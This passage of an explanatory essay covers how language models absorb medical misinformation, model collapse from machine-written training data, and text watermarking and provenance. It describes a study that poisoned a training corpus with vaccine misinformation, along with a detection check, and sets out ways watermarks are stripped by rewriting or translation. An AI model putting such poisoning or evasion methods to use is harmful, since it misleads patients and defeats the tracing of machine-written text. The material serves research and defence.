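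The same group's second study was far larger. Omar and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* gives the design: 20 models, more than 3.4 million prompts and three kinds of text. Some of the false claims came from discussions on social media. Others were single false recommendations that the researchers inserted into real hospital discharge notes, and the rest came from 300 simulated cases. Each claim appeared once in neutral wording and ten times with a different faulty argument attached, such as a hasty generalisation. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions only nine models and over a million prompts, without explaining the difference.)

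Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. They accepted almost 47% of those in the discharge notes but only 9% of those from social media. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* also emphasises that clinical wording misled the models.

The contrast between 47% and 9% probably exaggerates the effect of clinical formatting, because the two kinds of text contained different false claims. Health myths from social media have often been debunked online, and a model may have learned the rebuttals. The researchers had just written the false recommendations in the patient notes, so nobody had debunked those. A fairer test would put the same claim in both a discharge note and a social media post.

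The faulty arguments come closer to such a test, because the claim stays the same while the argument around it changes. Most of them made the models less likely to accept the claim than the neutral wording did. Two made the models more likely to accept it: an appeal to authority, such as a senior doctor's endorsement, and a slippery slope, which predicts a chain of bad consequences. Apparent authority therefore seems to make a model more likely to accept a false claim, though by less than the comparison of discharge notes with social media suggests. An invented author with a doctorate could have the same effect when a chatbot retrieves a page from a herbal handbook.

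Models have improved since these tests, and GPT-4o, the best of the six in the first study, dates from 2024. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used the same method in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They object to counting every failure equally, because acting on a made-up treatment protocol is quite different from receiving a made-up citation. The same objection applies to the 66% and the 32%. Elaborating on a non-existent blood test may waste a laboratory's time, but accepting a false instruction in a discharge note may send a patient home with the wrong drug.

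## Experiments that train models on false or machine-written text

Omar and colleagues put invented details into the prompt, which did not change the models. To find out how false text affects a model during training, researchers have to train models on it deliberately. Some add a known quantity of falsehoods to a corpus and then check how the model's answers change. Others train a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one.

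### Planted medical misinformation

In a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, an open training corpus that includes medical papers from PubMed. They replaced a small part of the corpus with medical misinformation written by a language model, then tested models trained on the altered corpus.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes a test in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, averaging less than a printed page each. Harmful content in the output rose by 4.8%. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, the rise occurred in answers to adversarial prompts, which testers write to provoke bad answers.

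It is unclear from either account whether the 4.8% increase is relative or in percentage points. If 10% of answers had been harmful before, a relative increase would raise the figure to about 10.5%, and an increase in percentage points would raise it to 14.8%. It is surprising that one token in 100,000 had any measurable effect.

NYU Langone, the hospital group where some of the researchers work, says the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4. This can't be literally true, because outsiders have no access to GPT-4's training data. In the same account, NYU Langone correctly names the Pile as the target.

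The altered models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. This is probably because few of the questions concern vaccines. If 1% of an exam is about vaccines and a model starts getting half of those questions wrong, its score falls by only half a percentage point. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, omits this result, although it matters a great deal to a hospital choosing a model by its exam scores. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* sensibly concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety.

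Alber and colleagues also developed a way to check a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Software looks for claims about such relationships in an answer and flags any that the graph does not support.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful output. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful output caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one in five flags was a false alarm. That share of false alarms would probably be higher in everyday use, where most answers are harmless.

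Because the check uses only the answer, it could also catch a falsehood that a chatbot had retrieved from the web or made up. But a true statement about an obscure herb would fail the check if the herb were missing from the graph. And a graph that records only which drug treats which disease cannot catch a wrong dose.

### How often a model has to see a false statement

The 2,000 planted articles were all about vaccines. A guide to medicinal herbs that gives one wrong dose adds only one false sentence to a corpus, unless other writers copy it.

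Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much repetition helps language models learn a fact. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and generated many differently worded documents about each one. They mixed a set number of these documents into the models' training text, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. The models did about as well as guessing on facts missing from the training text. Accuracy rose with the number of documents about a fact, although each extra document helped less than the one before.

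If the results for silver-plated bicycles also hold for false doses, an error in one book will probably affect models like these much less than an error repeated in hundreds of texts. Fewer mentions might be enough to affect a larger model.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo, whose training corpus is public. The chance of a correct answer rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times the fact was mentioned in the corpus, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

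How often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine whether a model learns it. The models in *LMEnt* (2025), a study of how knowledge develops during training, learned some facts that their corpus mentioned only one to ten times and forgot some that it mentioned more than a thousand times. The study counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly. That is a generous standard for knowledge, but a reasonable one for judging whether a model has learned a dangerous error, since a single wrong answer can hurt someone.

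It is also unclear whether the share of false text matters more than the amount. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models grow. If the same is true of medical misinformation, 2,000 articles could be as harmful in a corpus a hundred times the size, where they would make up 0.00001% of the text.

Text repeated in one language has little effect on a model's answers in another. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and Arabic and found that, when it answered in one language, a document in the other was worth only 0.9% as much as a document in the same language. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. An error in English herbals might therefore rarely appear in a chatbot's Arabic answers, but an English correction might also do little to fix an error that a model learned from Arabic pages. The largest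 commercial models may share more between languages than these did.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Correct statements in the training data also contradict most stray errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when right and wrong answers are equally common. The main experiment trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random mistakes in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

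Krestnikov then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

share of correct solution = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. The largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% against random mistakes. Against a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. It therefore slightly favoured correct solutions over random mistakes, but not over a consistent false rule.

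Krestnikov shows that the usual test, which compares the correct solution with just one wrong one, gives misleading results. On that test, the same model gave the correct solution the higher probability 87.4% of the time, well above the 59%. When a model assigns probability to a mistake but cannot predict which one, it divides that probability among many wrong solutions. Each is then less probable than the correct solution, even if together they are equally probable.

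A likely explanation is that a model can learn a false rule in the same way as a true one but cannot predict a random mistake. Results from larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, give this some support. When those models could learn which wrong answer would accompany each problem, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43%. In a different experiment, however, models preferred the truth to one consistent false rule, and Krestnikov could not explain why. The three smallest models showed no preference for correct solutions, even over random mistakes.

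How this applies to handbooks depends on whether language models make scattered mistakes or repeat the same one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, and wrong doses that varied as much would partly cancel out in a corpus. But if a popular model usually gives the same wrong dose for a herb, hundreds of publishers who use it will print that dose. If twenty websites copy a false dose from one herbal, it also becomes a consistent claim in a later model's training data, even though nobody coordinated the copying.

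*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) looked for disputed medical claims already in open corpora. In some corpora, a substantial share of the documents that mentioned a claim supported it. Models seemed more likely to repeat a claim when that share was larger. The comparison covers only three models, and widely supported false claims may also differ from others in other ways, so it cannot prove that the documents caused the answers.

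The models' answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked directly about the evidence, general-purpose models denied 85% of the unsupported claims and endorsed 10%. Models adapted for medicine endorsed 17% when asked directly and 27% when the question assumed the claim was true, as worried patients' questions often do.

### Training on the output of earlier models

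Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They describe an early stage, in which models lose rare content, and a late stage, in which the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

The researchers began with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a replacement for the whole set of articles, the next model was trained on the replacement, and so on. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The first model scored 34 on real articles. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later models scored 20 to 28 points worse. The ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, produced a list of jackrabbits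 with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

The same process can be followed with numbers instead of text:

1. Pick n numbers at random from a bell curve.
2. Calculate their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean and so measures how spread out they are.
3. Draw a new bell curve with that mean and variance.
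4. Pick n numbers from the new curve, discard the old ones and repeat.

A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the mean of the curve it came from. The calculated variance is therefore a little too small on average, by a factor of (1 − 1/n), and the loss builds up:

expected variance after k rounds = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, about 37% is left.

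This formula holds if step 2 divides the total squared distance by n. Shumailov and colleagues instead divide by n − 1, as statisticians often do to correct the bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but they prove that the variance in any single run shrinks to zero. Both are true because a few runs with very large variance keep the average from falling. In a typical run with n = 100, only about 36% of the variance would be left after 100 rounds, even with the correction.

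The numbers far from the middle are the first to go. For text, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly a rare word disappears if each model copies the frequencies in its training text as closely as it can. If the word occurs c times in the original, then

chance that it survives k rounds ≈ 1 − exp(−c × g)

Here g equals 1 after one round. Each later round replaces g with 1 − exp(−g), so g falls to about 0.17 after ten rounds and 0.02 after a hundred.

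| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

A word that drops out cannot return, because the next model has no example to learn it from.

Safety advice often concerns rare cases, such as a drug interaction that affects one patient in several thousand or the one deadly lookalike of a popular mushroom. A handbook written by a later-generation model could describe the common case correctly and leave out the exception. But the table applies equally to falsehoods, so a wrong dose that appears once is just as likely to disappear as a warning that appears once.

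Suresh and colleagues consider their results fairly reassuring, because words that occurred more often take longer to disappear. Real corpora are enormous, so anything reasonably common should last for many generations. But chatbots' usual settings favour probable words, so their output doesn't match the original word frequencies and rare words disappear faster. Shumailov and colleagues also generated their text with a method that searches for probable sequences, which may have made the collapse worse.

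### What happens when the original text stays

New web pages do not replace all the old ones, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training text with machine-written text and adding machine-written text to it. They trained small models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation got worse at predicting the original stories. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or slightly better. The models trained only on new stories declined faster when those stories were sampled at a lower temperature, which makes probable words even more likely to be chosen.

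GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first generation of data, but it does not show that human text has a quality that machine text lacks.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler statistical model, in which they can calculate the error exactly. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, each round's contribution gets diluted, and round i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first:

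1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < 1.65

When each round's model-generated data replaces the earlier data, the error after 100 rounds is 100 times as large as after the first, but it is at most about 1.6 times as large when the new data is added to the old. The larger amount of data explains only part of this difference. If every round uses as much data as the accumulated set, but all of it comes from the latest model, the error grows about fivefold in 100 rounds and keeps rising.

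When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, even with accumulated data. Later models kept the main differences between faces but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Avoiding collapse means that the damage stops growing, but some damage can remain. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

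New human text continues to appear as well. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a corpus that keeps everything and gains both human and machine-written text in every round. They prove that, under certain conditions, the models get closer and closer to the true pattern of the human text:

error after t rounds ≤ constant × t^(−r)

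The exponent r is the smaller of the human share of the new text and the speed at which the model would learn from human text alone. If the two are equal, the bound has an extra logarithmic factor. In a test with a small GPT model and Wikipedia articles, 10% human text in each round was enough to keep the output varied for 50 rounds. With no human text, the output became repetitive and unrelated to the prompt.

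This guarantee is weak when little of the new text is human. If 10% of it is human, r is at most 0.1, and halving the limit on the error takes at least 1,024 times as many rounds. If all the text is human and r is 0.5, it takes four times as many. The actual error may fall much faster than the limit, and in the test the models kept improving. Wang, Niu and Li acknowledge that the usual way of training language models does not directly meet the conditions of their proof.

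### Tests on medical text

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on medical records similar to those on children's stories. In one, the researchers trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. Each later generation started from the same base model and trained only on reports written by the previous generation. By the fourth generation, the number of different words in the reports had fallen from 12,078 to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the researchers' sample, while pneumonia and other common diagnoses remained.

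Another system wrote its reports from real X-rays. Every generation used the same 9,781 images but was trained on the previous generation's reports. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of nothing acute in patients who had a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3% over four generations. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%. The reports became more dangerous mainly through omissions, which a reader cannot detect by checking the statements that remain.

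He and colleagues also asked two doctors to correct 100 discharge summaries. The doctors rewrote 57% of the first model's text, which had trained on real summaries, and an average of 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. The first model needed this much correction before any contamination, so it is a poor stand-in for the systems a hospital would buy today.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The researchers give the fall in an overall safety score as 55% in one place and 70% in another. The score fell from 0.843 to 0.381, which is a 55% drop. Detection of a collapsed lung falls from 82% to 30% in one passage, but elsewhere the final model finds a collapsed lung in 95% of all images, which is hard to reconcile with reports that were mostly reassuring. The general decline is clear, but the exact rates need checking.

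The researchers then tested how much real text would prevent the damage, using 5,000 reports in each round.

| Real reports in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| None | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

The starting model's perplexity was about 5.4, so replacing a quarter of the machine-written reports with real ones prevented most of the rise. Yet the models trained with 25% real reports used only 43 different words in the reports they wrote, fewer than the 62 used by models trained with none. They could still predict a varied report by a human radiologist, but they wrote almost the same report every time. He et al. recommend that at least half to three quarters of the text be real.

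They also conclude that adding more machine-written reports speeds the decline, because perplexity reached 346.6 when they increased the number to 25,000. But the spread around the 211.5 was almost as large as that figure, so the difference could be chance, and it is safer to conclude that the extra reports did not help.

The closed loop in these experiments is an extreme case, because a hospital would have to discard every human-written report four times over to reproduce it. Contamination in real records may be more gradual, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A more plausible danger is that doctors approve machine-written reports that omit findings, and the hospital files them as human work.

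### A varied model can still repeat a wrong dose

Keeping human text in the training data protects a model's variety but does not remove errors in that text. Wang, Niu and Li show in a corollary to their proof that if the human text contains the same bias in every round, the models converge on the biased version. If most human herbals gave the same false dose, a series of models could avoid collapse entirely and still learn it. The models that reproduced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" were among the best of their time.

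Accumulating text across generations can help errors survive, because a corpus that keeps all earlier text also keeps its mistakes, including those that would have disappeared if each generation had started with a new corpus.

A simple equation shows how errors could build up without any collapse. The numbers in it are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for handbooks. Suppose that a share s of each new corpus is machine-written and that 1 − s is human text with an error rate of h. A model trained on the corpus repeats errors at the rate it finds there, e, and adds new ones at a rate of m. Checkers then remove a share d of the machine-written errors before the text enters the next corpus. In the long run, the error rate settles where

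e = (1 − s)h + s(1 − d)(e + m)

Solving for e gives

e = [(1 − s)h + s(1 − d)m] ÷ [1 − s(1 − d)]

If s = 0.5, h = 1% and m = 2%, and nobody checks the text, the error rate rises from 1% to 2% in the first generation, then to 2.5% and 2.75%, and approaches 3%. It triples even though half of every corpus is fresh human text, five times the share that kept the output varied in Wang, Niu and Li's test. If checkers remove half of the machine-written errors, the error rate settles at about 1.3%.

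| Machine-written share | No errors removed | Half removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 19% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

Without checking, the share of machine-written text greatly affects the error rate. With good checking, more machine-written text lowers the error rate, because the equation assumes that nobody checks the human text. The turning point is d = m ÷ (h + m), whatever the value of s. In this example, machine-written text raises the corpus's error rate unless checkers remove at least two thirds of the machine errors.

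The equation treats all errors alike, but real models do not. Krestnikov's results suggest that scattered mistakes would partly fade while consistent ones would survive, so the remaining errors might be fewer than the equation predicts but harder to recognise. Better models would also add fewer new errors, which would lower m.

Existing studies give a rough range for d. The knowledge-graph check caught 91.9% of harmful output in its test. At that rate, the error rate in a corpus that is half machine-written would settle at about 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of the non-existent references in a set of preprints remained in the published journal versions. If reviewers and editors missed the same share of other errors, d would be about 0.15 and the error rate would settle at 2.3%.

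## Watermarks and labels on machine-written text

Anyone who wants to check machine-written text before it enters the next training corpus first has to find it. AI-text detectors guess from the style. A company that runs a language model can instead watermark the text by using a secret key to steer the model's choice of words, then later test a passage for the resulting pattern. Several of the largest companies now do this, mainly because European law requires them to mark generated text. The pattern is in the words, so it survives copying and even printing. It is weakest in short factual passages, which make up much of a handbook, and it doesn't show whether the text is true.

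### Green tokens and red tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). For each new token (a word or part of a word):

1. Software combines the preceding token with a secret key to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is called γ, and is often one half.
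3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. The model turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

Suppose "mild" and "gentle" are equally likely to come next and only "gentle" is green. Setting δ = 2 raises the probability of "gentle" from 50% to about 88%. If its probability had been only 0.1%, the same boost would raise it to about 0.7%, so the watermark rarely makes the model choose an unsuitable word. The lists change with every preceding token, so "gentle" may well be red the next time, and a reader sees no pattern.

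The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance would produce about 100 green tokens, give or take 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of 4, which human text should exceed only about three times in 100,000.

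The length of text needed to reach that threshold depends heavily on how far the watermark shifts the green share.

| Green share (γ = 0.5) | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 80% | 45 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

A 200-token species entry with 55% green tokens would score 1.4, which human text often reaches by chance. A 40,000-token guidebook with the same share of green tokens would score 20. A detector could therefore show with near certainty that a model helped write the book, but not whether a model wrote the entry on death caps.

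The formula treats each token as an independent coin toss, but tokens in real text depend on one another. If a herbal repeats a stock phrase on every page and the phrase happens to be green, the detector counts the same coincidence many times. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) avoids this by counting each combination of token and context only once, and replaces the z-score with an exact calculation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. In a scan of a million human-written passages, an increase in the false-positive rate from three in 100,000 to 1% would raise the number of false alarms from 30 to 10,000.

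### SynthID-Text

Adding δ changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. Another family of watermarks leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the random numbers used to make each choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are effectively random, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether they came from its digits.

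SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, uses a tournament to choose tokens. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and scores each one using the key and the preceding tokens. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances.

In a simplified tournament with one round, "mild" and "gentle" each have a probability of 50%, and the key gives "gentle" a score of 1 and "mild" a score of 0. The software draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score. "Mild" wins only if both draws produce it, which happens 25% of the time, so "gentle" wins the other 75%. Across many contexts, the key gives each word the higher score equally often, so each still appears half the time. If the model gives one word a probability of 99%, both draws nearly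 always produce that word, so the tournament has almost no effect. To test a text, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them. The average should be higher than chance if the tournament picked the words.

According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has one mode that preserves quality and another that gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark signal. Google tested the quality-preserving mode on about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot. According to Anthropic, Google served the watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

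Google ran that test itself and reported only totals. Nemecek and colleagues tried the published software on two open models. The watermark made no more difference to prose than changing the random seed did. On computer code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's. The detector did little better than chance on code.

Ratings measure whether people liked an answer, so they would not reveal a change in the number of wrong doses. A watermark might make fabrications more consistent. The guarantee of unchanged quality covers only a single answer, and Nemecek and colleagues note that under one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike unless the developer varies the seed. When a model has not learned a dose, it may give several numbers similar probabilities, and the key then helps determine which one appears. Publishers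 who asked the same question in the same words might therefore get the same wrong number more often. This is speculative but worth testing, because Krestnikov's experiments suggest that consistent errors survive training better than scattered ones.

### Which companies mark text

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024 and released the method as open source that October, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of Google's method. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 old and new models with text watermarks. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes settings such as the temperature.

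OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. In October 2026 it announced a new one, textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a cross between the green-list scheme and Aaronson's, with a limit on how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to apply it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU within weeks. Customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface have to switch the watermark on, so someone who generates fifty handbooks that way can leave it off.

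| Company | Text marked by default | Access to the text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products | No public tool for text |
| Anthropic | All listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector Google opened to everyone in October is for images and videos.

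Without a key, an outsider can hardly tell whether a model's text has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude to reproduce a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. If the model's text is watermarked with a secret key, changing the digits should shift the choice of fruit in a consistent way. Ten early versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned version found a shift in that model but not in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked.

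But Fable refused 44% of the requests in that final test, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. An unwatermarked open model also showed a shift of the same size in one check. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began marking text from the other two models and one of them developed the same shift without refusing any requests. A real watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, although it took thousands of requests to reach that conclusion.

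Anthropic says its watermark carries nothing that identifies a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could identify customers without adding anything to the text, by giving each a different key, and that no outside test could rule this out. Such tracing might help an injured reader find the person behind an invented author. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds the watermark, not who generated the text.

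### How the mark gets lost

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo, the company's detector, set to a target false positive rate of 1%, found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400 tokens (about 150 and 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word a sentence. The EU's code of practice on marking excludes texts under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University. Many entries in a field guide are shorter than that, and so is almost any sentence a chatbot quotes from one.

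Watermarks are weak in factual text for the same reason as in mathematics, which is that the model often has little choice of the next word. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which the next word has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice for the watermark to influence. A model that accurately describes the color of a death cap's gills has equally little choice, because they are white. The watermark may therefore be weakest in the words that matter most to a forager and much stronger in a chatty introduction.

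Even light rewriting makes a watermark harder to detect. 정 (2026), in *"AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*, gives OpenAI's results for 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

The fall is steep in the green-list scheme because whether a token counts as green depends on the token before it. The detector can use a token only if both are unchanged. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the pairs stay intact, and the z of 4.2 in the earlier example falls to about 2.4. In the SynthID-Text setup that Desyatirikov used for reference, each score depends on the four preceding tokens, so only 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24%, of the five-token groups would stay intact after the same edit.

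Other software can do the rewriting. The United Nations University page describes a 2025 method that finds the tokens where the model had the most plausible alternatives and replaces only those, which removes most of the watermark but keeps the meaning. After Anthropic's announcement, a supposed removal tool received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

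Translation can remove a watermark or add one. If another program translates Claude's text, it replaces the original words, which removes the pattern they formed. When Claude translates a human author's book, it chooses every word of the translation, so the whole translation is watermarked.

Much machine-written text never had a watermark. This probably includes most of the mushroom guides of 2023 and the herbal paperbacks of 2025, which came out before Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text. Anyone can also produce text without a watermark by running an open model on their own computer. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content.

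Because each company uses a separate key, Anthropic's detector can find only Claude's watermark, and a negative result doesn't show whether ChatGPT, Gemini or a person wrote the text. A librarian who suspects a herbal is machine-written would need access to each company's detector, and none of the three is open to the public.

A watermark, like a positive result from an AI-text detector, does not mean that a text is wrong. If Claude translated a herbal from German, the translation would carry the watermark even if every dose in it were correct. A book that a person wrote to sell a cancer cure would have no watermark. Anthropic warns that a detected watermark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, for example by proofreading or summarising someone else's work.

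### Traces in models trained on marked text

Watermarks can also provide evidence about what a later model learned from. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) tested whether a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up the pattern. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts.) The watermarked text contains an excess of the favoured tokens after particular contexts, and the new model learns a little of that preference. Someone with the key can then look for the excess in the new model's output, even if its developer never used a watermark.

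*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter, reports that the test could detect training on watermarked text even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. The chance of getting such a result from a model that had never seen the text was below one in 100,000. Without watermarks, machine-written training text was difficult to detect in the most realistic situations.

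Testing models for traces of watermarked text would fill part of the gap that Wang and colleagues found in the evidence linking machine-assisted papers to later models. When a developer keeps a commercial model's training data secret, such a test could at least show that the developer had trained it on another company's output. The web has had far more marked text for the test to find since 2026, but only the companies that hold the keys can run it.

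The watermark's trace is much too coarse to follow one wrong dose, because it comes from thousands of small word choices across a large amount of text, and a single handbook contains very few of them. The vaccine misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted made up 0.001% of their corpus, compared with 5% for the watermarked text in the watermark experiment. The two percentages come from different stages of training, so the comparison is rough. To link an error to a particular book, researchers would still need distinctive wording or an invented name.

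The trace may also fade with further training. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained to imitate the output of watermarked models learned to write text that the detectors recognised, but lost this ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. Models also needed many more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text less. SynthID-Text and textGrain are designed to distort it very little, so they may leave fainter traces than a strong green-list watermark would.

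If a company trains a new model on a large amount of Claude's text, the model might learn Claude's watermark and trigger Claude's detector with some of its own output. According to the learnability study, someone could also deliberately imitate a company's watermark and attach it to harmful text to damage the company's reputation. A future foraging guide that tests positive may therefore have come from a model that Anthropic does not run.

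### Signed records

Provenance records describe a file's origin openly instead of hiding a pattern in it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. Software attaches a cryptographically signed note that records what made the file and what was changed later. If someone alters the note or the file, the signature no longer matches.

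C2PA records are most common in pictures. Claude attaches one when it creates a PNG or JPEG file, but marks ordinary text only with a watermark. The standard also allows records in PDF and e-book files, so a publisher could sign a field guide and list the tools used to make it. But when a reader copies a paragraph into a web page, the record stays in the original file, and a printed book has no metadata. OpenAI notes that uploads, screenshots and file format changes can also remove the record. A crawler that extracts only the words from a page would lose it too.

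A missing provenance record doesn't prove anything about a book, since most legitimate books have none. A valid record doesn't show that the contents are accurate, either. A signed record could correctly show that a particular company published a mushroom guide on a particular day, even if the guide describes the deadly destroying angel as edible.

For now, pictures are easier to check than text. Rijo reports that since May 2026 OpenAI has put a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark in the images its products generate, and its checking tool for images is public. Someone who suspects that a porcini photograph in a mushroom guide is artificial could upload it to that tool or to Google's. A positive result would be a good reason not to use the picture for identification, but a negative result would not show that the picture is a real photograph or that it is correctly labeled.

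### Certificates for human authors

Authors' organisations have instead labelled books that people wrote. The Authors Guild in the United States launched a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. An author declares that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks, and can then print the mark on the book. The Guild lists certified titles in a public database, where a buyer can check that the mark is genuine.

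The Guild relies mainly on the author's word, as Amazon does with its declarations about AI text. But registering leaves a record, and the Guild can take action against people who misuse its mark. The scheme is voluntary, so a self-published foraging guide does not need the mark, and a real mycologist's guide may lack it because the author never applied. Like a watermark, the mark concerns only who wrote the words, so a herbalist who sincerely recommends a dangerous dose could qualify for it.

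### What the law requires of a foraging guide

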